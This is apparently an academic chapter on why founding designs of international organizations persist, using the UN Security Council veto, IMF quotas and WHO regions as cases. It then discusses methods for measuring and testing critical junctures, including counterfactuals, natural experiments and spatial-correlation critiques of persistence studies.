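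Smaller states objected to the veto at the San Francisco conference. Australia proposed to remove it from decisions about settling disputes peacefully, and delegates rejected the proposal by 20 votes to 10, with 15 abstentions. The American senator Tom Connally told them they could go home and report that they had torn up the Charter, and he tore up a copy in front of them. The threat was credible because the Senate had kept the United States out of the League of Nations a generation earlier. Most governments preferred an organization with the veto to one without the great powers.

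By 1963 decolonization had more than doubled the membership, from 51 states to over 110, and African and Asian governments wanted more seats. In December the General Assembly voted 97 to 11 to enlarge the Council to fifteen and raise the number of votes needed from seven to nine. Of the permanent members, only China, then represented by the government in Taiwan, voted in favour. France and the Soviet Union voted against, and Britain and the United States abstained. Yet all five ratified the amendment, which took effect on 31 August 1965.

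The amendment gave elected members some collective power. When the permanent members all agreed, they had previously needed the votes of two of the six elected members to pass a resolution. Now they needed four of the ten, so seven elected members acting together could block it. But no permanent member lost its veto, and rejecting the amendment would have annoyed dozens of new states whose support both sides in the Cold War wanted. The case shows that the threshold for amendment can be met when those who hold the veto have little to lose.

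Proposals that would take more influence from the permanent members of the UN Security Council have failed. In 2005 Brazil, Germany, India and Japan proposed a Council of 25 with six new permanent seats, but never brought the plan to a vote. World leaders promised reform again in the Pact for the Future in 2024. As of 2026, the Council is still the same size as in 1965.

Members have found it easier to change how the UN Charter's rules are applied than to amend its text. The Charter requires the "concurring votes" of the Security Council's permanent members, which seems to require all of them to vote in favour. From the Council's early years, however, members treated an abstention as compatible with a valid decision, and the International Court of Justice accepted the practice in 1971. A permanent member can therefore let a resolution pass without endorsing it. Also in 1971, the General Assembly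 recognized the People's Republic as the representative of China, and in 1991 Russia took over the Soviet seat. Governments made both changes without amending the Charter, which still lists the Republic of China and the Soviet Union. Since 2022 the Assembly has also held a debate whenever a permanent member casts a veto, which causes that member some embarrassment but leaves its veto power intact.

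### IMF quotas

A member's IMF quota determines its required contribution and most of its voting power, and guides how much it can borrow. The economist Raymond Mikesell, who devised the original quota formula as a US Treasury official, explained in his memoir *The Bretton Woods Debates* (1994) that he had designed it to produce quotas chosen in advance. The formula therefore served to justify a division of influence that had already been decided, though it looks like a neutral way to set one.

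In April 1943 his superior, Harry Dexter White, asked him for a formula based on national income, trade, and holdings of gold and dollars. White also told him roughly what it should produce. The United States was to get about $2.9 billion and Britain with its colonies about half as much, followed by the Soviet Union and then China. Mikesell tried dozens of combinations before he found one that came close. The formula that the delegates used at Bretton Woods in 1944 was

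quota = (0.02Y + 0.05R + 0.10M + 0.10V) × (1 + X/Y)

where Y is national income, R is gold and dollar holdings, M is average imports, V is the largest variation in exports and X is average exports. Take an imaginary country with an income of $10 billion, reserves of $1 billion, imports and exports of $1 billion each, and a variation in exports of $0.5 billion. The first bracket comes to $400 million and the second to 1.1, so the quota is $440 million. Doubling the weight on reserves would raise it to $495 million, while a country without reserves would gain nothing. By adjusting such weights, Mikesell could move countries up or down the ranking.

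A memoir written fifty years later is weak evidence on its own, but a document from the time supports this one. The US State Department's *Joint Minutes of the Meeting of U.S. and U.K. Experts* record an agreement of 9 October 1943 that the formula was "to give" the United States no more than $3 billion and Britain about $1.3 billion. The experts also set aside a tenth of all quotas for adjustments. At Bretton Woods the United States received $2.75 billion of the $8.8 billion total, or 31 per cent, and Britain received exactly $1.3 billion. Many poorer countries asked for larger quotas and lower payments in gold, but the conference debated these requests and voted them down, according to a preface to the conference transcripts, published by the Cato Institute.

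Since then, the American quota share has fallen to about 17.4 per cent and the British share from nearly 15 to 4.2 per cent. The American veto has survived because members changed the voting threshold, a kind of persistence that anyone looking only for unchanged rules would miss. Amendments originally needed 80 per cent of the votes, so the United States would have lost its veto once its share fell below 20 per cent. As its share approached that level, members agreed to raise the requirement to 85 per cent, in an amendment that took effect in 1978.

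Quota shares are also hard to change because a member must consent to any change in its own quota. No country will readily accept a cut, so shares shift mainly when total quotas grow and some members' quotas grow faster than others'. If the total rises from 100 units to 150 and all the new units go to other members, a member with 10 units keeps them, but its share falls from 10 to 6.7 per cent. If every quota rises by half, the fund has more money but the shares do not change.

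IMF members last agreed on a significant shift in quota shares in 2010. The reform doubled total quotas and moved about six percentage points to emerging and developing economies, with China gaining most. The US Congress withheld its approval until December 2015, so the reform took effect only on 26 January 2016, when a linked amendment on the composition of the IMF's board entered into force. The next review ended with no increase in quotas. In December 2023 members approved a 50 per cent increase for everyone. Central Banking's *IMF members approve 50% increase in quotas* reported that this left voting shares unchanged, although many countries had demanded a reallocation.

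Even that increase has stalled. In April 2026 the IMF's managing director, Kristalina Georgieva, said she expected Congress to approve it during the year, according to Reuters' *IMF’s Georgieva says finalizing quota review would ensure ‘scary’ lending firepower* (2026). But *Bessent Urges IMF and World Bank to Refocus on Core Missions* (2026) reports that on 14 October the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, described the fund's resources as sufficient. Three days later the fund's steering committee was still urging members to complete their national approvals, according to the Chinese news site TMTPost's *中国人民银行行长潘功胜出席第54届国际货币与金融委员会会议*. At the same meeting, China's central bank governor asked for a new formula and a timetable.

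How outdated the present voting shares are depends partly on how one measures an economy. Boston University's *The IMF’s 17th General Review of Quotas Needs a New Formula* notes that emerging and developing economies produce 60 per cent of world output but hold 40 per cent of the votes. That output figure adjusts for lower prices in poorer countries. At market exchange rates, their share of output is only a little above 40 per cent, close to their share of the votes. China is more clearly underrepresented, with about 6 per cent of the votes and roughly a sixth of world output at market rates. This also makes reform harder to organize. In GlobalCapital's *West keeping grip on IMF risks global ‘fragmentation’*, Reza Baqir, a former governor of Pakistan's central bank, says that other emerging economies have less reason to unite behind a change that would mostly benefit one of them.

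The current formula, which dates from 2008, gives a weight of 50 per cent to output, 30 to openness, 15 to the variability of trade and capital flows, and 5 to reserves. These variables are similar to Mikesell's, though income now counts for more. In its *Diriyah Guiding Principles*, the IMF (2026) notes that members have agreed to work on a new formula, and calls for gradual reform and for "avoiding excessive change" in any member's share in a single review. The current review is due to end in 2028, and a large shift then looks unlikely under those principles.

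Very small members lost influence in another way. Every country originally received 250 basic votes on top of those attached to its quota, and basic votes made up about 11 per cent of the total. Quotas grew while the 250 stayed the same, so the share of basic votes fell to about 2 per cent, which is drift in Thelen's sense. A reform that took effect in 2011 tripled basic votes and fixed their share at about 5.5 per cent. Colodenco, Asef Horno and Zucker-Marques have since examined the effects of restoring basic votes to their original level.

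### The WHO's regions

No government can veto amendments to the WHO's Constitution, so the organization is a useful test of how much vetoes explain why founding designs last. Its most contested founding choice was to divide authority between its Geneva headquarters and regional offices.

When delegates met in New York in 1946 to create the WHO, the Americas already had a health organization, the Pan American Sanitary Bureau, founded in 1902. Its supporters refused to let the new body absorb it, so the WHO's Constitution provided that regional organizations such as the Bureau would join "in due course" and by mutual consent. Under a 1949 agreement, the Bureau became the WHO's office for the Americas but kept its own governing bodies and budget. The other regions also received offices and committees of member governments, and there are now six regions. Each committee in effect chooses its regional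 director, whom the WHO's Executive Board then appoints. The director-general in Geneva cannot simply pick or dismiss the six regional directors, who oversee most of the WHO's work in countries.

In *The path-dependent design of international organizations* (2015), the political scientist Tine Hanrieder studied what followed. Directors-general who wanted to reform the WHO needed the regions' cooperation, which gave the regions a chance to defend or extend their autonomy. Halfdan Mahler's campaign for primary health care in the 1970s and 1980s relied on the regional offices and gave them more responsibility. Gro Harlem Brundtland, who took over in 1998, wanted to create "one WHO" but left the regional structure in place. Hanrieder's account fits path dependence well, because the early concession to the regions meant that later reforms needed their agreement.

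The Ebola epidemic of 2014 put the WHO's regional structure under greater pressure. Critics blamed the slow response partly on the African regional office and its poor coordination with Geneva. In 2016 governments created a Health Emergencies Programme with a single budget and a line of command to the director-general. This was an example of layering, because the regional committees kept their powers. In 2025 Indonesia moved from the South-East Asia region to the Western Pacific, which shows that the regions' borders can change without ending the regional system.

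Centralizing the WHO would require two thirds of governments to give up influence over their own regional office. Every government has some of that influence, and few would be confident of having as much at headquarters in Geneva. So many governments benefit from the founding design that it hardly needs a veto to protect it.

### How often organizations die or stop working

The UN, the IMF and the WHO are unrepresentative because they all still exist. Between 1815 and 2005, governments founded 561 intergovernmental organizations with at least three member states, a permanent headquarters or secretariat, and regular meetings and budgets. Of these, 218 (39 per cent) had ceased to exist by 2015. They lasted 23 years on average, and about half lasted less than 20.

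This count defines death broadly. It covers organizations that members dissolved or allowed to expire, and those inactive for more than ten years. It also includes 61 that a successor replaced and 40 that merged with or were absorbed by another organization. Excluding the replacements and mergers, on the grounds that cooperation often continued under a new name, lowers the death rate to about a fifth.

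Global organizations are much less likely to end than regional ones. Since 1815, European regional organizations have been about seven times as likely to end as global ones at any given time. Technical bodies such as the Universal Postal Union also tended to survive. *The Death of Major International Organizations* identifies only 21 major organizations that ended in this period, and finds that major organizations ended at a considerably lower rate than minor ones.

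The risk that an international organization will cease to exist also falls with age, and levels off at around fifty years. This would fit with governments and officials adapting to an organization and so making it harder to abolish. But the weakest organizations tend to end early, so the older survivors would look sturdier even if no single organization became harder to abolish.

Many organizations that still exist achieve little. In *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, Gray (2018) examined 70 economic organizations that aimed at free trade among their members, using data from 1948 to 2013. She classed about 52 per cent as alive, 38 per cent as "zombies" and 10 per cent as dead. She counted an organization as dead in any year when the *Yearbook of International Organizations* did not list it or recorded it as inactive. She classed an active organization as a zombie if its members traded less than she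 estimated they would, given the size of their economies, the distance between them and ties such as a common language.

The measure is rough, because members may trade less than expected as a result of war or bad roads, and an organization may have taken on other work. The Economic Community of West African States, founded in 1975 to integrate the region's economies, did little to liberalize trade but moved into security in 1990 and became an important peacekeeper. Gray acknowledges that her classification does not capture success outside the original mandate. The 38 per cent figure is therefore better evidence of how often organizations fall short of their founding aims than of how many are useless.

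Gray's figure of 10 per cent is also hard to compare with the 39 per cent in the wider count, because her sample starts after the Second World War, covers one kind of organization and treats many renamed bodies separately. Inactive organizations can also become active again. The Arab Maghreb Union, for example, stopped meeting in 1994 and did not meet in full again until 2012.

### When the organization survives and its design does not

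These figures are weak evidence about whether founding designs last, because an organization can outlive its original rules. Of the 47 intergovernmental organizations that existed just before the First World War, 31 survived it. The survivors included the commissions that regulated shipping on the Rhine and the Danube. After the war, the victors removed Russia, Austria, Germany and Turkey from the Danube commission. They also moved the Rhine commission's headquarters from Mannheim to Strasbourg and gave France, Belgium, Italy and Britain seats on that commission. Both commissions count as survivors even though their membership rules had changed to suit the new balance of power.

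A design can also outlive its organization. Governments dissolved the League of Nations in 1946, but the UN Security Council kept the League Council's combination of permanent seats for great powers and elected seats for other states. A historian who tracked only organizations would miss this continuity.

*Life, Death, Inertia, Change* (2020) makes the related point that an organization's existence and the formal revisions of its charter do not reveal what happens inside it. The cases above also call for care, because whether a design persisted depends on which founding rule one examines. The Security Council has kept the veto, but its size and the meaning of an abstention have changed. At the IMF, the United States has kept its veto even though members' shares have changed.

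### Whether the rules last because they still serve members

Barbara Koremenos, Charles Lipson and Duncan Snidal argue in *The Rational Design of International Institutions* (2001) that governments deliberately choose an institution's membership, scope, centralization, control and flexibility to suit the problem they face. They expect states that contribute more to receive more control, as in the IMF. They also expect states to want more control over decisions when the future is uncertain, which helps explain why the great powers insisted on a veto in 1945. On this view, a rule that lasts for decades probably still suits the institution's members, who would otherwise renegotiate it.

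Gray objects that governments often let an organization drift instead. One of her examples is the Caribbean Community, whose founders put its secretariat in Georgetown to acknowledge the role of Guyana's prime minister, Forbes Burnham. Guyana was then about as well off as other members. It later became one of the poorest countries in the hemisphere, violent crime in the capital rose, and the secretariat had trouble filling senior posts. Nobody had designed the organization to struggle, but its members kept the headquarters in Georgetown even as circumstances changed.

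The IMF is further evidence against the simple version of the argument. Its members have agreed that they should work on a new formula, yet the old one remains in use, so its survival cannot mean that they are all content with it. A defender could reply that a rule needs to serve only those whose consent is required to change it, which fits the Security Council very well. But the argument then becomes nearly the same as the one about amendment thresholds, because it explains the rule's survival by who can block a change rather than by how well the rule solves a common problem.

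The two approaches work better as answers to separate questions. Rational design explains why founders wanted rules that would be hard to amend, because the great powers would not have joined on other terms. It explains less well why those rules remain now that the membership has nearly quadrupled and the relative sizes of economies have changed.

Thresholds cannot be the whole explanation either. Phillip Lipscy's *Renegotiating the World Order* (2017) compares the IMF with the World Bank. The two began at the same conference with almost the same members, similar voting shares and similar rules. Lipscy found that voting shares in the Bank adjusted more readily to changes in members' economic weight, and he attributes this to members having more alternatives to the Bank. A government dissatisfied with the Bank can turn to regional development banks, bilateral aid or private lenders, so the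 Bank has to accommodate rising powers or lose their support. A country in a currency crisis has few substitutes for the IMF, so dissatisfied members have less leverage when they threaten to go elsewhere.

The comparison is persuasive because it holds so much of the founding design constant, though two organizations can differ in ways nobody has measured. It also helps explain why the Security Council's design has lasted. No other body can impose binding sanctions on every UN member, so a government that wants a permanent seat cannot get an equivalent by leaving the UN.

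The WHO is harder to reconcile with Lipscy's argument. Donors created the vaccine alliance Gavi in 2000 and the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria in 2002. They used these alternatives to work around the WHO without changing its regional structure. Lipscy's theory mainly concerns how members share influence, so the case does not refute it. But while alternatives can strengthen the demand for reform, they can also reduce it if the governments most able to press for change take their money elsewhere.

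Leaving an organization has similarly mixed effects. *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?* examined withdrawals between 1815 and 2014 and found that one member's exit often made no difference to an organization's survival, while several departures raised the risk that the organization would die. The departure of a region's dominant power could prompt the remaining members to reform and strengthen the organization.

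## How to measure a juncture and test claims about it

Capoccia and Kelemen define a juncture's temporal leverage as the length of its effect relative to the length of the juncture. The 1945 San Francisco conference scores very highly on this measure, because delegates completed the UN Charter in two months and the veto it contains has lasted for more than eighty years. But the great powers might have insisted on a veto whatever the delegates did, in which case the conference hardly changed the result. Capoccia and Kelemen therefore add a second measure, the probability jump, which is how much the chance of the outcome rose during the juncture.

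### Combining the two measures

They combine the measures in a single score:

CJ = [(P₁ − P₀) / (1 − ln P₁)] × ln(T₁ / T₀)

P₀ is the lowest probability of the outcome immediately before or during the juncture, and P₁ is its probability afterwards. T₀ is the length of the juncture, and T₁ is the time from its end to the outcome. The term 1 − ln P₁ gives more weight to a jump that leaves the outcome nearly certain, so a rise from 0.45 to 0.95 counts for more than a rise from 0.1 to 0.6.

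The jump is measured from the lowest probability during the juncture because some junctures end with the old institution still in place. Suppose a democracy has a 0.9 chance of surviving before a crisis, 0.4 at the worst point and 0.9 again afterwards. Comparing the probabilities before and after the crisis would give a jump of zero, even though decisions made during the crisis may have saved the democracy.

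A hypothetical juncture lasts two years, has a sixty-year legacy, and raises the probability of the outcome from 0.2 to 0.7. The first part of the formula is 0.5 / 1.357, or about 0.37. The second is the natural logarithm of 60 / 2, or about 3.4. The score is the product of the two, about 1.25. The table shows how the score changes with the inputs.

| | P₀ | P₁ | Juncture (years) | Legacy (years) | Score |
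|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.2 | 0.7 | 2 | 60 | 1.25 |
| Outcome already more likely | 0.4 | 0.7 | 2 | 60 | 0.75 |
| Longer juncture | 0.2 | 0.7 | 20 | 60 | 0.40 |
| Legacy ten times as long | 0.2 | 0.7 | 2 | 600 | 2.10 |

Because of the logarithm, a legacy ten times as long less than doubles the score. Without the logarithm, junctures in the distant past would score highest even if they had barely affected the outcome.

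The formula also explains why an early decision can matter more than a final one. Capoccia and Kelemen compare a decision made years before the outcome, which raised its probability from 0.1 to 0.6, with one made hours before, which raised it from 0.9 to 0.95. The first part of the formula is about 0.33 for the early decision and 0.05 for the late one.

The score depends heavily on how a researcher dates the juncture. The European Court of Justice announced its two main doctrines in 1963 and 1964, but national courts and governments accepted them only gradually, and the doctrines were not established across the Community until 1979. If the legacy is measured up to 2007, when Capoccia and Kelemen published their article, the logarithm is about 3.1 for a juncture of two years and about 0.6 for one of sixteen years.

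T₁ is also ambiguous. Capoccia and Kelemen define it as the time until the outcome, but in their German example they compare the single month of January 1933 with the twelve years the Nazi regime lasted. A researcher who used the formula would have to choose one definition and apply it to every case. Capoccia and Kelemen offer the formula to make explicit what historians already assume when they argue over which of two moments mattered more. They do not expect historians to calculate scores.

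### Why the probabilities are hard to estimate

January 1933 happened only once, so nobody can count how often such a month ends in dictatorship. Any estimate of that probability rests on judgement, as García-Montoya and Mahoney's percentages do. People who know how events ended also tend to overestimate how likely that ending was, which raises their estimate of P₀ and makes the jump look smaller than it was.

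The jump in probability also depends on how the researcher describes the outcome. If Turner was right that by January 1933 full democracy could no longer return, that month's decisions hardly changed the probability that Germany would be a dictatorship, but they greatly raised the probability that it would be a Nazi one.

### Building a counterfactual

Estimating a probability jump requires a counterfactual, an account of what would have happened if someone had decided differently. Historians long dismissed such accounts as "virtual history", but researchers have since developed rules to constrain them. President Masaryk's decision not to ban Czechoslovakia's Sudeten German party before the 1935 election is a useful case for illustrating these rules.

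The researcher begins with an option that decision-makers had and seriously considered, ideally one they only narrowly rejected. A ban qualifies because Masaryk could have imposed one and had reasons not to. An offer of independence to the Sudeten Germans would not qualify without evidence that the government had discussed it. Mahoney adds that the option should be one theory would have led people to expect.

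The next step is to change that decision and as little else as possible, which methodologists call the minimal-rewrite rule. In the altered history, Nazi Germany is still next door, and the right wing of the Agrarian Party still hopes to govern with the Sudeten Germans. A scenario in which Masaryk bans the Sudeten German party and his coalition holds together without difficulty breaks the rule, because it changes the Agrarians as well as the president's decision.

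The researcher then traces the consequences, starting with the most immediate. A ban might have split the coalition within weeks. The party's voters might have stayed at home or supported a successor under another name. Each further step is less certain, and Capoccia and Kelemen would rule out a counterfactual whose cause and effect are so far apart that other things could not have stayed equal. This counterfactual can plausibly extend to the 1935 election and the government formed after it, but not easily to 1938, when the decisions of foreign powers mattered most.

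Finally, the researcher looks for evidence that a ban was feasible. It would help to know whether the police would have enforced it and whether the Agrarians had threatened to leave the government over it. The risk to the coalition suggests that Masaryk had to choose between two bad options, which weakens any claim that a different decision would have made democracy safer.

Capoccia and Kelemen's favourite example meets these rules less well. They call the inclusion of Article 177 in the Treaty of Rome highly contingent because a low-level official had suggested it, but they do not report that negotiators debated leaving it out. Someone else might have proposed a similar procedure a few months later, and assessing that possibility would require drafts and minutes from the negotiations.

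### What archives and process tracing add

Researchers gather this evidence by process tracing, which means following a decision step by step and checking whether the records fit the proposed cause better than its rivals. If Masaryk held back because he expected parliament to moderate the party, there should be pre-election letters or notes in which he said so. If he held back to save his coalition, there should be warnings from Agrarian ministers. A reason that appears only in later memoirs may be an excuse.

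*The Logic of Critical Event Analysis* proposes breaking the path from the event to the final outcome into steps and testing each one. This shows where a long argument is weakest. For example, the records may prove that a minister chose freely but contain nothing to connect that choice with the law passed ten years later.

Some researchers model the decision as a game, listing each player's options and what each would gain or lose. To solve the game, they must work out what would have followed from moves nobody made, which makes the counterfactuals explicit. In the Czechoslovak case, the value of a ban to Masaryk would depend on what he expected the Agrarians to do next. Capoccia and Kelemen think such models can clarify a case but warn that they may leave out too much. A model can also reproduce the outcome without describing what caused it, so researchers still need evidence that the players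 reasoned as the model assumes. An ordinary narrative stays closer to the records, though its detail may obscure the important decision.

### Natural experiments and their weak point

Archives can show that people had a choice, but they are less useful for showing that the choice still affects lives centuries later, because places that received different institutions may have differed from the start. A fertile valley might attract both large colonial estates and, later, prosperous towns, so the two would appear together even if the estates had no effect on the towns. The political scientist David Waldner has urged researchers on critical junctures to deal more precisely with such "backdoor paths".

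Economists try to rule out other explanations by finding natural experiments, cases where a place got an institution for reasons unrelated to the later outcome. From 1573 to 1812, Spain forced Indigenous communities in one part of the Andes to send a seventh of their men to work in silver and mercury mines, a system called the *mita*. The economist Melissa Dell compared households on either side of the old boundary and found that those inside the *mita* area now consume about a quarter less. If the land and people on the two sides were otherwise alike, the *mita* is the likely cause.

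Studies of this kind test the legacy of an institution but not the decision to create it. *Experiments About Institutions* (Callen, Weigel and Yuchtman 2024) points out that economists usually want institutions to be assigned arbitrarily, so they learn much more about what institutions did than about why people adopted them.

*The Standard Errors of Persistence* (Kelly 2019) questions whether even the legacies are real. Researchers usually judge an estimated legacy by its t statistic, which is the estimate divided by its standard error. If the places in a study are independent, chance alone produces a t statistic above 2 or below −2 about 5 per cent of the time. Studies of historical persistence often report values of 4, 5 or more, which seem far too large to be due to chance.

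But places are not independent. Kelly imagines average incomes as heights on a map. Rich towns usually have rich neighbours, so the map has broad hills and valleys. A map of medieval heresy trials would have them too. The hills on one map will often line up by chance with hills or valleys on the other.

To see how often this happens, Kelly scattered 200 points at random over a square and gave each point two unrelated random values, both similar to the values at nearby points. When the similarity faded out over a tenth of the square's width, about 20 per cent of the tests produced a t statistic above 2. When it faded out over three tenths, nearly half did, and a t statistic had to reach 5.5 to be significant at the 5 per cent level. Kelly repeated the exercise with the Peruvian towns near the *mita* boundary, using random numbers in place of household consumption. Half of the tests found a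 difference across the boundary with a t statistic above 7.5.

Kelly then examined 27 studies from four leading economics journals. He started with the Moran statistic, which measures whether a regression's errors are similar in neighbouring places. It was above 2 in 17 of the 23 studies for which he plotted it, and above 30 in two of them. Next, he replaced the historical variable in each study with spatially correlated noise to see how often the noise predicted the modern outcome better than the real variable did. He also replaced the modern outcome with noise to see whether the historical variable still seemed to explain it. Only about a quarter of the results were robust.

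The results differed greatly between studies. In one that linked medieval pogroms to antisemitism in the Nazi period, noise explained the later antisemitism better than the pogroms did in 53 per cent of the simulations. In another, on the lasting effects of Africa's slave trades, noise explained the outcome better than the slave trades did in only about 1 per cent.

These figures do not refute any single study, and Kelly says they were not meant to. He tested only the leading regression in each paper, usually without most of the control variables, and he had to choose how quickly the similarity between neighbours fades with distance. Still, the results show that a high t statistic is much weaker evidence of a legacy than it appears.

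### Replies and better tests

Several of these studies had already used a correction, devised by the econometrician Timothy Conley, that allows for correlation between places within a chosen distance. The distances were often short. One study of Africa used three degrees, or roughly 330 kilometres, on a continent that spans about 70 degrees. Kelly found that a longer distance lowered the t statistics substantially but did not fully solve the problem, because results for Africa still needed a t statistic of about 3 to pass a true 5 per cent test.

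Later papers tried other tests. *Understanding Persistence* (2020) applied three checks for spatial trends to 25 studies, and the estimated effects typically fell by more than half. Kelly (2021) compared twenty studies with noise that had the same estimated spatial structure as their data, and few did substantially better than the noise. Conley then joined the project, and the reworked paper, *The Standard Errors of Persistence* (Conley and Kelly 2024), introduced a new regression procedure and two diagnostic tests, one of which replaces the historical treatment with noise. *Using Multiple Outcomes to Adjust Standard Errors for Spatial Correlation* (DellaVigna, Imbens and colleagues 2025) instead uses other variables measured in the same places to estimate how strongly those places are correlated.

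A defender of the original studies could reasonably object that some of these checks remove real effects. If the *mita* impoverished a whole region, its towns would resemble one another partly because of the *mita*, and a control for regional trends would remove some of the effect the researcher wants to measure. But if the statistics cannot separate the legacy from the regional pattern, researchers need other evidence, such as records of who owned the land and where governments built roads in the intervening centuries.

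### What can be tested while institutions are changing

All these methods are used to study junctures after they end. Callen and colleagues argue that this leads researchers to study mostly the cases in which institutions changed. Studying junctures afterward also makes it hard to learn what people believed at the time, although share prices sometimes reveal what investors expected. They propose identifying critical junctures as they happen, by asking people what institutions they expect in future. If answers vary widely, or many people are unsure, several futures may be possible.

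They tried this with a quarterly NATO survey of about 11,500 Afghans on whether the national army would defeat the Taliban in the next few years. In September 2008, 39 per cent thought it would, 23 per cent thought it would not, and 34 per cent were unsure. The share expecting the Taliban's defeat rose by about 8 percentage points after a request for 60,000 more American troops leaked, and fell by almost as much after news of a withdrawal.

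People also used state courts more in districts where more of them expected the army to win. Callen and colleagues expected this link to be weaker where people disagreed, because a court ruling is worth less if the neighbours doubt that the state will last. The data are consistent with this, but the result is significant only at the 10 per cent level, and not even at that level once the analysis allows for a separate trend in each district.

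Measuring uncertainty is a promising way to find junctures that ended without change. But people can be unsure about an outcome that is already settled, or confident about one that is still open, so uncertainty is not the same as contingency in most of its senses. Callen and colleagues also treat the whole period from 2001 to 2021 as a plausible juncture in Afghanistan, but twenty years is a long time for constraints to stay loose by Capoccia and Kelemen's standard.

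Callen, Levy and colleagues extend the idea to the past by using newspapers in place of surveys (*Detecting Critical Junctures as They Unfold*, 2026). They trained a classifier based on a large language model to recognize uncertainty about institutions and applied it to 11.95 million articles in the London *Times*. Their index is high in some periods when no formal change followed, and it rises before the First World War earlier than established measures of risk do. By this measure, institutional uncertainty in the United States and Britain is as high today as in the early 1940s. The index depends on what the editors of one British newspaper chose to print. The language model may also have been trained on accounts of what happened in 1914, so it is important to check that this does not affect how it classifies prewar articles.

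Researchers can also run experiments while institutions are changing. Callen and colleagues found 64 articles of this kind in 15 leading journals. In Sierra Leone, the two largest parties agreed to have the method of choosing parliamentary candidates assigned at random. Some candidates were chosen in the usual way, by party leaders, and others after public debates and a poll of voters. The more open method produced candidates who were closer to what voters wanted and had better records of providing public goods.

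An experiment in Hong Kong bears on Ermakoff's account of how people follow one another. Researchers told students how many others planned to join an anti-authoritarian protest. Students became less likely to go when they learned that turnout would be higher than they had thought, and more likely to go when they learned that it would be lower. Granovetter's threshold model would predict the opposite. The finding does not refute Ermakoff, because a noble who resisted alone on 4 August 1789 risked reprisals, while a protester may feel less needed in a large crowd. But it does show that researchers should not assume that people in a crisis want to do what others are doing.

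Other experiments show that a new organization may change little. An aid programme in Sierra Leone set up village councils to manage public works, partly to give more people a say in local decisions. The villages got better infrastructure, but researchers found little sign that local decision-making had become more inclusive.

Researchers can't assign constitutions to countries at random, so most experiments on institutions study villages, voters or tax collectors. These experiments can show how people respond to a rule or a belief, which helps researchers judge whether a counterfactual is plausible, but they seldom run long enough to show a legacy. India's reservation of a third of local political positions for women is an exception, because it began in the early 1990s and governments chose the places at random. The policy later increased the number of women who ran for state and national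 office.

### Evidence against a claimed juncture

Any of these observations would count against a claim that a particular period was a critical juncture:

- The people who supposedly had a choice had ruled out every alternative before the period began.
- They had the same motives and opportunities in the years before and after, so they could easily have made the same decision at another time.
- A similar country took the option that this one rejected and ended up with the same institution.
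- The places that differ today already differed in the same way before the juncture.
- The supposed legacy rises and falls with a cause that is still operating.
- Random numbers with the same spatial pattern predict the modern outcome as well as the historical event does.

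## Where prepared proposals enter the causal chain

Evidence that decision-makers had several options in a crisis does not explain why they chose the one they did. One possible explanation, the prepared-ideas thesis, is that they used a proposal somebody had already written. This thesis has weak, middle and strong versions, and critical juncture theory does not support them equally.

### Three versions of the thesis

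The weak thesis is that preparation changes which options people have. A draft treaty can add options by offering rules that officials could not have worked out in a few weeks. It can also reduce them, because ministers who are short of time may discuss only the text in front of them. Friedman's hope of keeping options open is a version of this thesis.

The middle thesis is that leaders are more likely to adopt a proposal if someone prepared it before the crisis. They may still reject most of the prepared proposals they see, or improvise.

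The strong thesis is that the available proposals determine the outcome of a crisis. If so, a historian who knew which proposals existed when the crisis began could work out the outcome without knowing who was in charge.

Critical juncture theory is easy to reconcile with the weak thesis. If prior conditions limit the options, existing proposals can be among those conditions. Capoccia cites Evan Lieberman's comparison of Brazil and South Africa, whose constitution-makers had plausible alternatives that would have led to very different tax states. However, a written proposal widens the range of options only if it is politically workable, which rules out a draft that no minister would have considered.

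The theory neither requires nor excludes the middle thesis, which treats preparation as a contributing cause that makes an outcome more likely without guaranteeing it. Arguing against Mahoney, Dunning defends the use of such causes in case studies and points to Nina Tannenwald's research on why the United States did not use nuclear weapons in crises in the decades after 1945. Tannenwald writes 21 times that something "constrains" and 11 times that it "inhibits", and both words describe a change in likelihood. Her main explanation is a taboo against nuclear weapons, so she is treating an idea as a contributing cause.

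The strong thesis conflicts with Capoccia and Kelemen's definition of a critical juncture as a period when choices are especially likely to affect the outcome. If the same proposal would have won whoever was in charge, leaders' choices were not especially likely to matter, and the crisis was not a juncture for that institution. The drafters would have made the decisive choices, perhaps slowly and in ordinary times. The Colliers' framework leaves more room for the strong thesis. They wrote that some junctures allow "considerable discretion", while in others the apparent choice is deeply embedded in earlier conditions.

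The British Reform Act of 1832, which redistributed seats in Parliament and gave more men the vote, is evidence against the strong thesis. Both the elite and the wider public had demanded reform since the mid-eighteenth century, and the House of Commons rejected Prime Minister William Pitt's reform bill in 1785. Thomas Ertman, whose study Capoccia summarizes, found that demand grew during economic distress and shrank during national emergencies and prosperity. Ertman attributes the eventual reform to a series of decisions between 1827 and 1835, especially those of the Duke of Wellington and Robert Peel. Neither wanted to reform Parliament, but in 1829 they granted Catholics the right to sit in it. This split their party, and a government committed to reform took office the next year.

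Other scholars think the pressure for reform built up continuously, which would make 1832 a tipping point. Ertman's evidence that demand rose and fell counts against this, although demand can fluctuate and still grow over several decades. On either view, reformers had proposals long before Parliament accepted one. The case is much weaker evidence about the middle thesis, because there was no similar crisis without prepared proposals to compare it with.

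### Critical antecedents

A proposal drafted before a crisis affects the outcome only if somebody uses it. Slater and Simmons's "Informative Regress" (2010) calls this kind of condition a critical antecedent, meaning one that exists before a juncture and combines with causes at work during it to shape the outcome.

The article's title plays on the problem of infinite regress. Every cause has earlier causes, so a historian can always go further back. Collier and Munck report that Robinson, for example, explains colonial institutions partly by differences between the colonizing monarchies, and traces those differences to the collapse of the Western Roman Empire. Slater and Simmons consider going further back informative if it uncovers earlier differences that helped cause the later ones.

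A critical antecedent differs between cases and has its effect through what people do during the juncture. Many earlier conditions do not meet this standard. All the cases share a background similarity, so it cannot by itself explain why they came to differ. A rival cause does differ between cases, but it would have produced the same result without the juncture. For example, if one of two countries was already richer before a crisis, and its wealth fully explains why it has better schools today, then the reforms it made during the crisis do not explain its better schools.

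Slater and Soifer (2020), in *The Indigenous Inheritance*, apply the idea to state infrastructural power, a government's ability to carry out its decisions throughout its territory. Both Peru and Malaysia became independent with a sharp division between indigenous people and the rest of the population. This division hindered state building in nineteenth-century Peru and encouraged it in Malaysia after the Second World War, but did not determine the outcome in either country. In both, it influenced which threats people perceived and which social groups allied with the state.

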